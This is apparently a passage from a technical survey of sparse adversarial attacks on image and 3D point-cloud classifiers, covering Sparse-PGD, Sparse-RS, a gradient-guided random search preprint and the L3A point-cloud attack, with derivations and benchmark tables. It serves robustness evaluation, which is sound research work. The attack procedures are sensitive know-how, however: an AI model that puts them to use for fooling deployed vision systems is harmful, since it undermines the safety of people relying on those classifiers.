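Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, give every pixel a preference $\tilde{m}_i$ that persists from step to step. Like SAIF, their attack writes the perturbation as a mask times a set of colour changes, $\delta = m \odot p$. The mask is 1 for the $k$ pixels with the highest preferences and 0 for the rest. At each step, the attack moves the colour changes $p$ by the sign of the gradient and adjusts the preferences in proportion to

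$$\sigma'(\tilde{m}_i) \sum_c \frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_{ic}} \, p_{ic}$$

where $L$ is the loss that the attack wants to raise and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid, an S-shaped function. For a pixel in the support, the sum plays the part of a drop score. For a pixel outside, it predicts the gain from adding that pixel with the colour change already stored for it.

Suppose $k$ = 2 and three pixels have preferences of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5. If the third pixel's preference grows by 0.2 per step while the others stay the same, it reaches 0.9 after two steps and the third pixel replaces the second. Under PGD₀, a pixel that needs two steps to overtake another never replaces it.

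Zhong and Liu use two versions of the attack, which follow different gradients when changing colours. The projected version updates only the $k$ pixels in the support, which refines the current choice. The unprojected version updates all pixels, so those outside the support already have better colours when they enter it. Neither is stronger on every network. In both versions, if the support stays the same for three steps without success, the attack draws new random preferences.

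They tested these parts on a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 perturbations. With 20 pixels, PGD₀ without restarts left a robust accuracy of 49.4%. Splitting the perturbation into a mask and colour changes weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy to 58.0%. Adding the persistent preferences lowered it to 33.9%, and redrawing them when progress stalled lowered it further to 18.1%.

Sparse-PGD accepts every step, even when the new set of pixels raises the margin. It relies on later gradients to correct the mistake.

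### Sparse-RS: random exchanges with a test

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a black-box attack that doesn't use the gradient. The attack starts by giving $k$ random pixels random extreme colours, with red, green and blue each at 0 or 1. At each step it restores a random selection of these pixels and gives the same number of new pixels random extreme colours. It keeps the exchange only if the loss improves, which for an ordinary attack means that the margin falls.

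The attack exchanges many pixels at a time at first and fewer later. A large exchange can sometimes lower the margin when smaller ones can't. Suppose $k$ = 2, the original margin is 0.5, and the two changed pixels each lower it by 0.1. Two other pixels would lower it by 1, but only if both change. Exchanging one pixel raises the margin from 0.3 to 0.4, so the attack rejects it, but exchanging both at once lowers the margin to −0.5.

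This simple search did better than PGD₀, although PGD₀ could use the network's gradients. With 50 pixels on ImageNet, the search reduced robust accuracy to 1.8% on a VGG network and 4.2% on a ResNet-50, while PGD₀ reduced it to 13.0% and 18.8%. With 150 pixels on the VGG network, the search succeeded on every image, with a median of 25 queries. Neither network had adversarial training.

### Sparse-AutoAttack: running all three

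When Zhong and Liu compared Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS, the stronger attack depended on how the classifier had been trained. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 20 pixels, Sparse-PGD was stronger against networks trained on L1 or L2 perturbations, while Sparse-RS was stronger against those trained on L-infinity perturbations and much stronger against a network trained on Sparse-PGD's own perturbations. That last network kept 75.3% robust accuracy against the stronger version of Sparse-PGD but only 36.2% against Sparse-RS. Testing it only with this gradient attack would have overestimated its robustness by about 39 points.

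They therefore combined the attacks in an ensemble, sparse-AutoAttack. It runs the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD, then the projected version, then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 steps each, and stops on an image once one attack succeeds. On one L2-trained network, robust accuracy was 8.5%, 9.1% and 12.7% under the three attacks separately and 7.2% under the ensemble, so each attack missed some images that another could break. But the attacks do not share information, so Sparse-PGD still never tests whether its gradient-based choices helped, and Sparse-RS still picks the exchanges it tests at random.

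*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), an attack that does both in one run. The paper is a 2026 preprint that names no authors or venue, and its code was not yet public, so its results need independent confirmation. GRS is based on measurements of how reliable the gradient is when a pixel changes completely.

### Why full pixel changes are hard to predict

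The section on linear classifiers gave the preprint's error bound for a single pixel. It follows from adding up the effect of the change along the way. Suppose pixel $i$ changes by $v$, a list of $C$ colour changes. The gradient predicts the total effect as if the slope stayed constant, but after a fraction $t$ of the way, the slope may have drifted by as much as $\lambda_i t \|v\|_2$. Adding up the drift over the whole path limits the error to

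$$\int_0^1 \lambda_i \, t \, \|v\|_2^2 \, dt = \frac{\lambda_i \|v\|_2^2}{2} \le \frac{\lambda_i C}{2}$$

because each colour value can move by at most 1.

If the pixel moved a hundredth as far, the predicted gain would shrink by a factor of 100, but the error bound would shrink by a factor of 10,000. For a full change with three colour values and $\lambda_i$ = 0.4, the error can reach 0.6, so a predicted gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any gain.

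The preprint does not estimate $\lambda_i$ for real networks. Many networks also have sharp bends where no finite $\lambda_i$ exists, so the bound explains why predictions can fail but does not measure how often they do.

### Which predictions turned out to be reliable

To find out, the preprint stopped a trial search partway and compared the gradient's predictions with the true effects. At each stop, it tested every addition, with the new pixel at the extreme colour the gradient indicated, and every removal. The table shows how well the predicted order matched the true order after almost 1,000 steps. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means the predicted order tends to be reversed.

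| Networks | Add score | Drop score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, four robust networks | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | −0.17 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, four L2-trained networks and one L-infinity-trained transformer | 0.11 to 0.27 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, four other L-infinity-trained networks | 0.22 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, standard network | 0.00 | 0.14 |
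| CIFAR-10, two networks trained with Sparse-PGD | −0.24, −0.17 | −0.15, −0.14 |

On the ImageNet networks, wasted changes are much easier to identify than new changes that will help. The same holds, less strongly, for the L2-trained networks and the transformer on CIFAR-10. It does not hold for the other four L-infinity-trained networks, where the add score was at least as reliable as the drop score.

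The error bound cannot explain the difference, because removing a pixel is as large a change as adding one. The difference may arise partly because the two scores rank different groups of pixels. On ImageNet with $k$ = 50, the drop score ranks 50 pixels that the search has already selected for their effect. The add score ranks 50,126 candidates, most of which hardly affect the margin, so small errors can change their order.

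The highest add scores were particularly misleading on ImageNet. On one robust ResNet-18, the top 0.1% of candidates, about 50 pixels, were predicted to lower the margin by an average of 0.074, but adding them one at a time raised it by an average of 0.020. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the top candidates did lower the margin, but only by 0.072 instead of the predicted 0.461.

The gradient was a somewhat better guide to which colour to give a particular pixel, since that requires only the sign of the gradient in each colour channel, not a comparison with thousands of other pixels. The colour given by the signs was the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases on the study's nine publicly available robust CIFAR-10 networks, and in 15% to 23% on ImageNet. A random guess would be right in 12.5% of cases.

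### How GRS proposes an exchange

GRS starts from $k$ random pixels and draws the pixels to add and remove at random, but with unequal probabilities. It first standardizes each set of scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A pixel with standardized score $z$ then has a probability proportional to

$$e^{z/T}$$

The temperature $T$ determines how closely the attack follows the ranking. For additions, $z$ comes from the add score and $T$ is 4, so a pixel two standard deviations above the mean is 1.6 times as likely to be added as an average one. For removals, $z$ comes from the drop score with its sign reversed, so pixels that contribute less are more likely to be removed. Here $T$ is 1, so a pixel whose reversed score is two standard deviations above the mean is 7.4 times as likely to be removed as an average one.

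A high temperature also limits the damage when the ranking is wrong. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and the helpful additions score, on average, half a standard deviation below the mean. At $T$ = 4, the preprint's bound guarantees that the attack draws helpful additions at least 86% as often as it would by choosing uniformly. At $T$ = 1, the guarantee falls to 37%.

Even at $T$ = 4, the attack follows the add score quite closely on robust ImageNet networks, because a few pixels have extreme scores. On three of these networks, the top 1% of pixels received 18% to 24% of the probability, compared with 3% to 5% on CIFAR-10. At $T$ = 2, the attack would in effect have chosen among about two pixels.

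The gradient, and therefore each pixel's score, stays the same until GRS accepts an exchange. To keep the search from returning to the same few pixels, GRS excludes every pixel it has already proposed to add or remove. It lifts these exclusions when it accepts an exchange or when too few pixels remain.

GRS sets each new pixel to the extreme colour given by the signs of its gradient, then runs the network on the changed image. It accepts the exchange only if the true margin falls. As in Sparse-RS, the number of pixels per exchange starts at 80% of $k$ and shrinks over time.

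### One exchange, step by step

For example, an attack on grey pixels might have $k$ = 3 and a current margin of 0.30. As before, $g$ is how much the margin falls per unit of brightness. Pixels A, B and C are in the support, and D, E and F are unchanged.

| Pixel | $g$ | Current or proposed change | Score | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +0.8 | drop score 0.40 | 6% |
| B | −0.3 | −0.6 | drop score 0.18 | 25% |
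| C | 0.04 | +0.5 | drop score 0.02 | 69% |
| D, brightness 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.8 | add score 0.32 | 43% |
| E, brightness 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.7 | add score 0.21 | 34% |
| F, brightness 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | add score 0.05 | 23% |

The attack will probably remove C, which seems to contribute almost nothing, but it could plausibly add any of D, E and F. Suppose it draws C and D. It restores C to its original brightness and raises D to 1. The scores predict a margin of 0.30 + 0.02 − 0.32 = 0, but when the attack runs the network, the margin is 0.34, because brightening D stopped lowering the margin partway. The attack rejects the exchange and puts C and D on the excluded list.

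The attack next draws B and E from the remaining pixels. The predicted margin is 0.30 + 0.18 − 0.21 = 0.27, but the true margin is 0.22. The prediction was wrong again, this time in the attacker's favour, and the attack accepts the exchange. It then computes new scores from the gradient at the new image and clears the list, so it can try to replace C again.

### Results against the ensemble

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested GRS on 12 CIFAR-10 networks, one with two pixel limits, and on five ImageNet networks with 50 pixels. In 17 of these 18 main settings, GRS was at least as strong as the best single attack in the ensemble and left robust accuracy at most one point higher than the whole ensemble did. It was significantly stronger than the whole ensemble in eight settings. If the two were equally strong everywhere, 18 tests would produce about one significant difference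 by chance.

The table shows a selection of the results. "Sparse-PGD" is the better of the two versions on each network.

| Network and pixel limit | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 trained against L-infinity, 20 | 10.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 trained against L2, 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28 trained against L2 (Rebuffi), 20 | 15.4% | 18.2% | 13.7% | 11.8% |
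| CIFAR-10, sAT, 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES, 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50, 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 (Salman), 50 | 10.5% | 9.5% | 7.6% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT-S12, 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

The exception among the main settings is the L2-trained ResNet-18, where the ensemble broke 50 images that GRS missed and GRS broke 15 that the ensemble missed. Sparse-PGD alone also did better than GRS there. On the standard ImageNet ResNet-50, the ensemble was significantly stronger with 100 pixels, at 0.3% against 0.9%. With 50 pixels, it was significantly stronger than one of three GRS runs with different random seeds.

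GRS also used less computation. Counting a forward pass as one unit and a backward pass as two, a full run of 10,000 steps takes 30,000 units for GRS and up to 70,000 for the ensemble. In timed tests on CIFAR-10, GRS was 3.7 to 5.0 times as fast as the ensemble's attacks, but these tests ran every attack on every image. In normal use, the ensemble skips images that it has already broken, which narrows the gap.

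The comparison with Sparse-RS alone is less favourable to GRS. Both attacks took 10,000 steps, but GRS used three times as much computation. Zhong and Liu had found that Sparse-RS was still improving after 10,000 queries, so a longer run might have closed part of the gap.

Attacks that choose pixels in other ways were mostly much weaker than GRS at the same limits. On the nine publicly available robust CIFAR-10 networks, GRS left robust accuracies of 3% to 12%, PGD₀ 15% to 30%, σ-zero 19% to 37% and GreedyPixel 48% to 69%. These limits put σ-zero at a disadvantage, because it minimizes the number of changed colour values instead of making the best use of $k$ pixels. On two of the robust ImageNet networks, σ-zero performed as well as GRS.

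GRS still fails on some images where other attacks succeed. On the ImageNet transformer XCiT-S12, GRS left 26.4% of the images correctly classified and the ensemble left 28.4%, but only 23.4% withstood both, so the model's true robust accuracy is at most 23.4%.

### Why testing each exchange matters

In the preprint, making GRS accept every exchange raised robust accuracy by 9.1 to 29.2 points on the ten networks tested. No other part of the attack had nearly as large an effect.

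A simplified case shows why. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has 50 helpful pixels and an attack with $k$ = 20 needs any 10 of them. If it chooses exchanges blindly but keeps only those that help, the first helpful exchange takes about 20 attempts on average:

$$\frac{20}{20} \times \frac{50}{1004} \approx \frac{1}{20}$$

The last helpful pixel takes about 45 attempts, since fewer helpful pixels are left to add and some exchanges would remove ones already chosen. All ten take about 300 attempts. If the attack instead accepts every blind exchange, it must hold ten helpful pixels at once by luck, which happens at most about once in 70 million steps.

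However, the preprint's experiment does not show that accepting every step weakens Sparse-PGD. On the L2-trained ResNet-18, GRS without the acceptance test left 24.4% of the images correctly classified, while Sparse-PGD, which also accepts every step, left only 5.8%. Sparse-PGD changes its pixel scores gradually, so one bad gradient rarely replaces many pixels. GRS draws new pixels at random at each step, so without the acceptance test nothing preserves its progress.

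The gradient still helped with the acceptance test in place. On five CIFAR-10 settings, an earlier version of GRS left robust accuracy 1.3 to 5.9 points lower than the same search with purely random exchanges. Choosing colours by the gradient's sign accounted for 0.9 to 2.5 points, more than any other single use of the gradient in that version.

Following the drop score closely helped less than the correlations might suggest. With random additions on two robust ImageNet networks, removing pixels at $T$ = 1 instead of at random lowered robust accuracy from 9.8% to 8.8% and from 9.4% to 8.2%. Each difference is only five or six images out of 500. Following the add score just as closely made the attack clearly weaker, leaving robust accuracies of 13.0% and 11.0%, compared with 7.4% and 7.8% for the final attack.

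The preprint used these same 500 images to choose the removal temperature and the excluded list, and to decide to drop a step that adjusted colours without exchanging pixels. On separate ImageNet images, the three choices together improved the attack by 0.9 to 2.8 points with 50 pixels, although the smallest gain was not significant. On CIFAR-10, they made no significant difference.

### Networks on which the gradient misleads

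On sAT and sTRADES, the two networks trained with Sparse-PGD, both scores tended to rank pixels in the wrong order. The colour given by the gradient's signs was the best of the eight about as often as a randomly chosen colour would be. Early in the search, gradient-guided exchanges lowered the margin less often than random ones.

Even so, GRS was level with Sparse-RS on sAT and 3.4 points stronger on sTRADES. Some of that advantage came from the excluded list, since removing it weakened GRS by 4.0 points on sTRADES. But replacing the guided choices with random ones also weakened the attack there, and the preprint doesn't explain why. Correlations over all pixels may miss a few candidates that matter over thousands of steps, or the gradient may become more informative after the last step measured.

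## Withdrawing budget from 3D points that contribute little

An attack can move a perturbed point in a 3D cloud part of the way back towards its original position and use the freed distance to move other points, whereas attacks that exchange pixels restore a pixel completely or not at all. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2021) built their L3A attack around this partial restoration in *Local Aggressive Adversarial Attacks on 3D Point Cloud*.

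L3A is meant to fix a problem with attacks that move every point at once. In the first iterations, the classifier is still confident, so the attack pushes all the points outward and soon uses almost the whole budget. From then on, one point can move further only if others move back. The attack has no rule for choosing which, so it can stall while the classifier still classifies the input correctly. Attacks that use the soft threshold avoid this by shrinking every change at each step, but L3A doesn't project its perturbation, so it has to free budget in another way.

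### What the points cost and what they contributed

Sun and colleagues first ran an attack on all the points of a cloud, with a budget of 0.3. They define a point's cost as the length of its displacement, and its contribution as the rise in the classifier's confidence when that point alone returns to its original position. A drop score estimates this contribution from the gradient.

They then sorted the points into ten groups by displacement, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale is probably relative to the largest displacement, since moving a single point by an actual distance of 1 would use more than three times the budget. Over 46% of the points lay between 0.1 and 0.3. These points used about 33% of the budget and made 14% of the total contribution, so they contributed about a third as much per unit of budget as the remaining points.

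Moving all these points back together could still reduce the attack's effect by more than 14%, because the test moved them back one at a time. PointNet, for example, keeps only the highest value of each feature among all the points. If two neighbouring points produce almost the same high value, moving either one back changes little, so both seem to contribute little even though moving both back could undo the attack.

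The points that moved furthest, between 0.6 and 1, made only about 3% of the contribution. Sun and colleagues see this as further evidence that the budget was poorly divided. However, few points moved that far, and the paper doesn't give their share of the budget. If they used 3% of it, their contribution per unit of budget was average.

With L3A, over 78% of the points stayed below 0.3, and the points that moved furthest contributed much more for about the same amount of perturbation. Withdrawal may explain only a small part of this difference, because L3A selects some of the points at the start and never moves the others. Most points would therefore fall into the lowest group even without withdrawal.

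### Three distances between point clouds

Sun and colleagues tested L3A with three measures of the total change. Let $A$ be the changed cloud, $B$ the original, and $b_i$ the original position of point $a_i$. Both clouds have $N$ points, and $d(p, S)$ is the distance from a point $p$ to the nearest point of a cloud $S$:

$$D_{L2} = \sum_i \|a_i - b_i\|_2$$

$$D_{\text{Chamfer}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \left[ d(a_i, B) + d(b_i, A) \right]$$

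$$D_{\text{Hausdorff}} = \max_i \; d(a_i, B)$$

The summed L2 distance compares each point with its own original position. The Chamfer distance averages the distance from each point to the nearest point of the other cloud, in both directions. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any changed point to its nearest original point.

For example, the table compares three changes to a cloud of 1,024 points spaced 0.04 apart on a flat surface. All three have the same summed L2 distance.

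| Change | Summed L2 | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point moves 0.3 straight off the surface | 0.3 | 0.00033 | 0.3 |
| Thirty scattered points move 0.01 off the surface | 0.3 | 0.00059 | 0.01 |
| One point moves 0.3 along the surface, onto another point's position | 0.3 | 0.00004 | 0 |

The summed L2 distance adds the lengths of the points' displacements without squaring them, so it works like an L1 budget across points. Concentrating all the movement on one point uses no more of the budget than spreading the same total movement over many. Sun and colleagues found that this distance can produce outliers, which they attribute to its lack of information about neighbouring points.

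The Chamfer distance doesn't prevent outliers either. It is smaller for the single stray point than for the thirty small bumps, because the stray point has no close neighbour in the original cloud, but the place it left still has close neighbours in the changed one. The distance also barely increases when points move along the surface, so an attacker can crowd them together in one area.

The Hausdorff distance is the only one of the three that penalizes the stray point heavily, and *Adaptive Local Adversarial Attacks on 3D Point Clouds for Augmented Reality* (2023) describes it as a common way to reduce outliers. But it works like a cap on each point, not a total that the points share. Suppose three points lie 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02 from the original cloud. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these, 0.10, and moving the other two points all the way back doesn't change it. Moving a point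 back therefore frees budget only if that point is the furthest away.

### Choosing the points and the wrong class

L3A first computes the gradient of the classification loss for every point. It takes the $m$ points with the largest gradients and groups each with its nearest neighbours to form $m$ clusters of $n$ points. Only these salient points can move.

The clusters overlap heavily, so 30 clusters of 30 points covered only 25% of the cloud, or about 257 points instead of 900. Enlarging each cluster to 50 points raised the share to just 27%, while using 50 clusters of 30 points raised it to 38%. With 50 clusters of 50 points, the attack could move 40% of the cloud. From the smallest selection to the largest, the attack's success rate rose from 95.5% to 96.8% on PointNet and from 89.9% to 92.9% on PointNet++, a later version that also uses information from each point's neighbourhood. On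 DGCNN, a network that connects neighbouring points in a graph, it rose from 95.2% to 98.5%.

L3A also tries to settle on one wrong class. An aeroplane may look a little like a car and a little like a bench to the classifier, and an attack that encourages both errors can move points in conflicting directions. Let $p_y$ be the probability of the true class, $p_w$ the highest probability of any wrong class, and $p_c$ the probability of each remaining class. L3A minimizes

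$$J = p_y + (1 - p_w) + 0.5 \left[ \max(\lambda - p_w + p_y, \; 0) + 1 - \frac{p_w}{\sum_c p_c} \right]$$

The first term lowers the probability of the true class. The second, the score loss, raises the probability of the leading wrong class. The bracket contains the contractive loss. Its first part pushes the leading wrong class to exceed the true class by $\lambda$, and its last part pushes down all the other wrong classes. The paper also uses $\lambda$ for the perturbation budget and doesn't say whether the two values are the same.

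Sun and colleagues plotted three examples: an aeroplane, a bench and a car. The attack with only the first term converged well on the aeroplane but poorly on the other two. With all the terms, it converged quickly on all three.

The last part of the loss has no lower limit, so the attack can give it too much weight. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.6, the leading wrong class 0.39 and the others 0.01 together. Shifting 0.005 from the others to the leading wrong class raises the fraction from 39 to 79 and lowers $J$ by about 20. The classifier still gives the true class a probability of 0.6, yet reducing that probability to zero would lower the first term by only 0.6.

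### The withdrawal algorithm, line by line

Sun and colleagues run the attack for 200 iterations and use the following procedure to release budget:

1. During the first 20% of the iterations, the attack runs without withdrawal, so that it can settle on a wrong class.
2. After this warm-up, the attack checks the distance $D$ at each iteration. It withdraws budget only if $D > \lambda - h$, where $h$ sets how close to the budget the perturbation must come.
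3. It records an anchor position $x_i'$ for each salient point. With the summed L2 distance, this is the point's own original position. With the Chamfer distance, it is the nearest position in the original cloud.
4. It compares the size of the attack gradient at each point with a threshold $w$. A point at or above the threshold takes its ordinary step.
5. A point below the threshold moves part of the way towards its anchor:

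$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - \eta \, \gamma \left\| \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} \right\| (x_i - x_i')$$

6. The attack sets the total gradient of that point to zero, so that the same iteration doesn't push it out again.

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, 0.001, and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. The paper gives no values for $\gamma$, $h$ or $w$.

Suppose an attack runs one round on three points with a budget of 0.30 under the summed L2 distance, and that $h$ is 0.02, $w$ is 0.5 and $\eta\gamma$ is 0.5. The three displacements add up to 0.29, which is more than the budget minus $h$ (0.28), so the attack withdraws budget.

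| Point | Displacement | Gradient size | What the attack does | New displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.12 | 2.0 | Takes an ordinary step of 0.01 outward | 0.13 |
| Q | 0.10 | 0.4 | Moves back by 20% | 0.08 |
| R | 0.07 | 0.1 | Moves back by 5% | 0.0665 |

Q and R together release 0.0235 and P uses 0.01 of it, so the total falls to 0.2765. This is below 0.28, so all three points can move outward again at the next iteration. If each moves by 0.01, the total rises to 0.3065, which is over the limit, but the attack responds only by withdrawing budget again.

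### Why the least useful points return least

The return step is proportional to the gradient, so the points with the least influence return the least. In the example, R has a quarter of Q's gradient and gives up a quarter of the percentage that Q does. If each gradient lies along the point's displacement, moving Q and R back raises the attack loss by about 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.0035 = 0.0084. Moving only R back, by the full 0.0235, would have raised it by only 0.0024.

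This effect can be extreme on PointNet, where a point that holds none of the highest feature values has a gradient of exactly zero, so the printed step doesn't move it at all. Step 6 can make matters worse for such a point by erasing its total gradient, including the part from the distance penalty, which would normally pull the point back.

Sun and colleagues use the Adam optimizer, which averages each new gradient with earlier ones. Setting a point's newest gradient to zero doesn't clear that average, so the point may keep drifting outward for several iterations unless the program stops it separately. Their published code may handle these cases differently from the printed algorithm.

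A small gradient can also be misleading, because it measures the effect of a further small movement, not what the point has contributed so far. A point might lower the classifier's confidence sharply over the first part of its path and have no effect beyond that. Its gradient would then be zero, but returning it completely would undo a large contribution. A small return step reduces the risk of this mistake, although Sun and colleagues don't give this as the reason for their rule. Their cost analysis measured contributions directly, so it supports withdrawing points that contribute little, but it doesn't show that small gradients identify them.

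### A penalty instead of a limit

Sun and colleagues describe the budget as a condition, $D < \lambda$, but L3A minimizes

$$L = J + \kappa D$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger distance makes the loss worse without making the perturbation invalid. The budget $\lambda$ doesn't appear in the penalty. It determines when withdrawal starts, and nothing in the printed method projects a perturbation that exceeds it back to the limit.

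The settings suggest that L3A often exceeded its budget, $\lambda$, which was 0.001, 0.0025 or 0.005 in the main experiments. Adam's first step moves each coordinate with a nonzero gradient by about the learning rate, here 0.001, so a point can move by up to 0.0017. With 300 salient points, the summed L2 distance after one step can be about 0.5, or 500 times the smallest budget. A single point that moves 0.0017 off the surface also exceeds a Hausdorff budget of 0.001.

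The results also suggest that the limit did little to restrict the attack. Raising $\lambda$ fivefold changed the success rate on undefended networks by at most 0.3 percentage points for all three distances. A limit that restricted the attack would normally have a larger effect, unless success was already as high as it could go. But on PointNet++, about 3% of the attacks still failed at every setting.

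In these experiments, if the total was far above $\lambda$ after the warm-up, the attack would have withdrawn budget at almost every iteration. The intended cycle, in which points move outward, lose budget and move outward again, requires the perturbation to stay close to the budget.

### Success with and without outlier removal

Sun and colleagues tested L3A on ModelNet40 shapes, using networks without adversarial training and using two defences that remove points before classification. Statistical outlier removal (SOR) removes points that lie unusually far from their neighbours, and simple random sampling (SRS) removes points at random.

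*Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes typical settings for SOR and SRS. Its SOR computes each point's average distance to its two nearest neighbours and removes the point if this exceeds $\mu + 1.1\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the whole cloud. With a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the threshold is 0.051. If a single point on a flat surface starts 0.04 from both neighbours and rises 0.03 off the surface, it is then 0.05 from them and stays. If it rises 0.3, it far exceeds the threshold and is removed. The paper's SRS drops 500 of the 1,024 points.

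The table gives the range of L3A's success rates over the three distances and three values of $\lambda$.

| Network | No defence | SOR | SRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 99.7% | 91.5–92.7% | 99.6–99.7% |
| PointNet++ | 96.8–97.4% | 92.4–94.4% | 88.5–90.5% |
| DGCNN | 98.8–99.0% | 95.7–97.0% | 95.8–97.8% |

Neither defence stopped many attacks. Sun and colleagues write that the attack success rate was always above 92%, but SRS reduced it to about 89.5% on average for PointNet++. This is a drop of 7.6 points, though their text gives 4.8.

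The small effect of SRS suggests that L3A doesn't rely on a handful of points. If a defence removes about half the cloud, as in the benchmark by Ji and colleagues, three particular points all survive only about 13% of the time. SOR's limited effect suggests that L3A doesn't rely on isolated outliers either. L3A selects neighbouring points together, and points that move as a group stay the same distance from each other, so SOR may not detect them.

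In the comparison with other attacks, L3A succeeded on 99.3% of the shapes on PointNet, 98.9% on PointNet++ and 99.9% on DGCNN. An attack that moves all the points and penalizes the Chamfer distance reached 100%, 97.7% and 99.6%. Attacks on selected points did worse. For example, Nudge succeeded on 97.4% of the shapes on PointNet but only 69.5% on DGCNN. The paper gives no distances for any of these attacks, so L3A may have divided its budget better than Nudge or just moved points further.

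In a later comparison, Ji and colleagues limited every attack that moves points to a change of 0.16 per coordinate. They created the changed clouds on their own PointNet and tested them on separately trained networks, most of which had defences. L3A's average success rate was 33.9%, third among eleven attacks, while projected gradient descent (PGD) applied to all the points averaged 51.8%. On an undefended PointNet, L3A reduced accuracy from 87.6% to 45.4%, and PGD reduced it to 34.3%.

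These averages seem to include shapes that the networks misclassified without an attack, since the weakest attack scored 12.5% even though accuracy under it was close to normal. The benchmark also provides little evidence about withdrawal, because under a cap on each coordinate, moving one point back doesn't allow another to move further. It does show that L3A is less successful on other networks than on the one whose gradients it uses.

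### How much withdrawal added

Sun and colleagues also ran the attack with and without its different parts. In the table, "both losses" means the score loss and the contractive loss.

| Version of the attack | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All points, basic loss | 98.3% | 96.1% | 100% |
| All points, withdrawal | 98.3% | 96.3% | 100% |
| All points, both losses | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
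| Salient points, basic loss | 97.2% | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| Salient points, withdrawal | 97.2% | 94.5% | 98.2% |
| Salient points, both losses | 99.6% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| Salient points, both losses, withdrawal (L3A) | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

Withdrawal alone barely changed the attack's success rate when all the points could move. On PointNet++, it raised the rate by 0.2 percentage points, or about five of the 2,468 test shapes. On DGCNN, it could not raise the rate because the basic attack already succeeded every time.

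The contractive loss, which targets one wrong class, increased the attack's success much more than withdrawing budget did. Added alone to the attack on all the points, it raised success from 98.3% to 100% on PointNet and from 96.1% to 99.9% on PointNet++.

Withdrawal helped more when combined with the salient points and both losses. It raised the success rate by 1.8 percentage points on PointNet++ and 1.0 on DGCNN, but lowered it by 0.3 on PointNet. Even the 1.8-point gain is uncertain, because the paper reports no repeated runs. The complete attack succeeded on 98.9% of the shapes on PointNet++ in this test, but on at most 97.4% in the undefended runs of the defence experiment. This unexplained difference is about as large as the gain from withdrawal.

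With the basic loss, restricting the attack to salient points lowered its success rate by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points but left most of the cloud unmoved. The complete L3A also succeeded slightly less often than the best attacks on all the points. Sun and colleagues accept this because they consider L3A's results closer to the original shapes.

The experiment could not measure the effect of withdrawal well, because almost every version of the attack succeeded and the budget was not a firm limit. A better test would fix the total displacement at a level where the basic attack often fails, then compare attacks with and without withdrawal. As a control, it could also move random points back by the same amount. Even a random map helped in the image experiments with importance maps, so part of the benefit of withdrawal might also come from dividing the budget unevenly, regardless of which points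 are moved back.

### Evidence about the shape

Sun and colleagues call withdrawal a greedy strategy but argue that it doesn't heavily disturb the cloud's appearance, because it works intermittently and lets the points move to better positions between withdrawals. They illustrate this with an attack on a car. Without withdrawal, the attack used its budget early, released some of it at iteration 50 through ordinary adjustment, and still failed. With withdrawal, it released about 0.7 of the budget at iteration 90, which let the confidence fall to 0.08. The cloud still looked like a car in their picture of the result.

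The printed step may not explain such a sudden release. The learning rate is 0.001, so if 0.7 means 70% of the budget and the attack released it in one iteration, $\gamma$ times the gradient size would have to be at least about 700 at some point. Without a value for $\gamma$, readers can't check whether this is plausible.

Intermittent withdrawal is also weak evidence that the final shape looks natural. Moving a point back towards its original position does not damage the shape, but other points can then use the released budget, and a few may move far enough to stand out. How noticeable the result is depends on the points' final positions, regardless of how often the attack withdrew budget.

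The paper gives no distortion measurements to support the claim, such as summed L2, Chamfer or Hausdorff distances for the finished clouds, and nobody rated the clouds' appearance. Besides the car, the evidence consists of pictures of other attacked shapes. The results with SOR give some indirect support, because an attack that depended on obvious stray points would probably have failed more often. However, a whole cluster that bulges out of the surface could survive SOR and still be easy to see.

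Ji and colleagues measured Chamfer and Hausdorff distances for L3A and the other attacks in their benchmark. They name four attacks as examples of changes that are hard to notice. L3A isn't among them, but the list is not a complete ranking. Low distances also wouldn't establish that L3A's changes are hard to notice. Liu and Hu argue in *Explicitly Perceiving and Preserving the Local Geometric Structures for 3D Point Cloud Attack* that distances computed over a whole cloud are a poor measure of changes to its geometry.

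## Moving few 3D points while keeping the shape plausible

One point slightly off a surface can be easier to notice than hundreds of points that have slid along it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, relate this to how people see shapes. Patterns in a photograph hide faint noise, but a point cloud has no texture or shading. People therefore judge it mostly by depth and outline, and a few stray points make a smooth outline look spiky.

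### Outward and sideways moves of equal length

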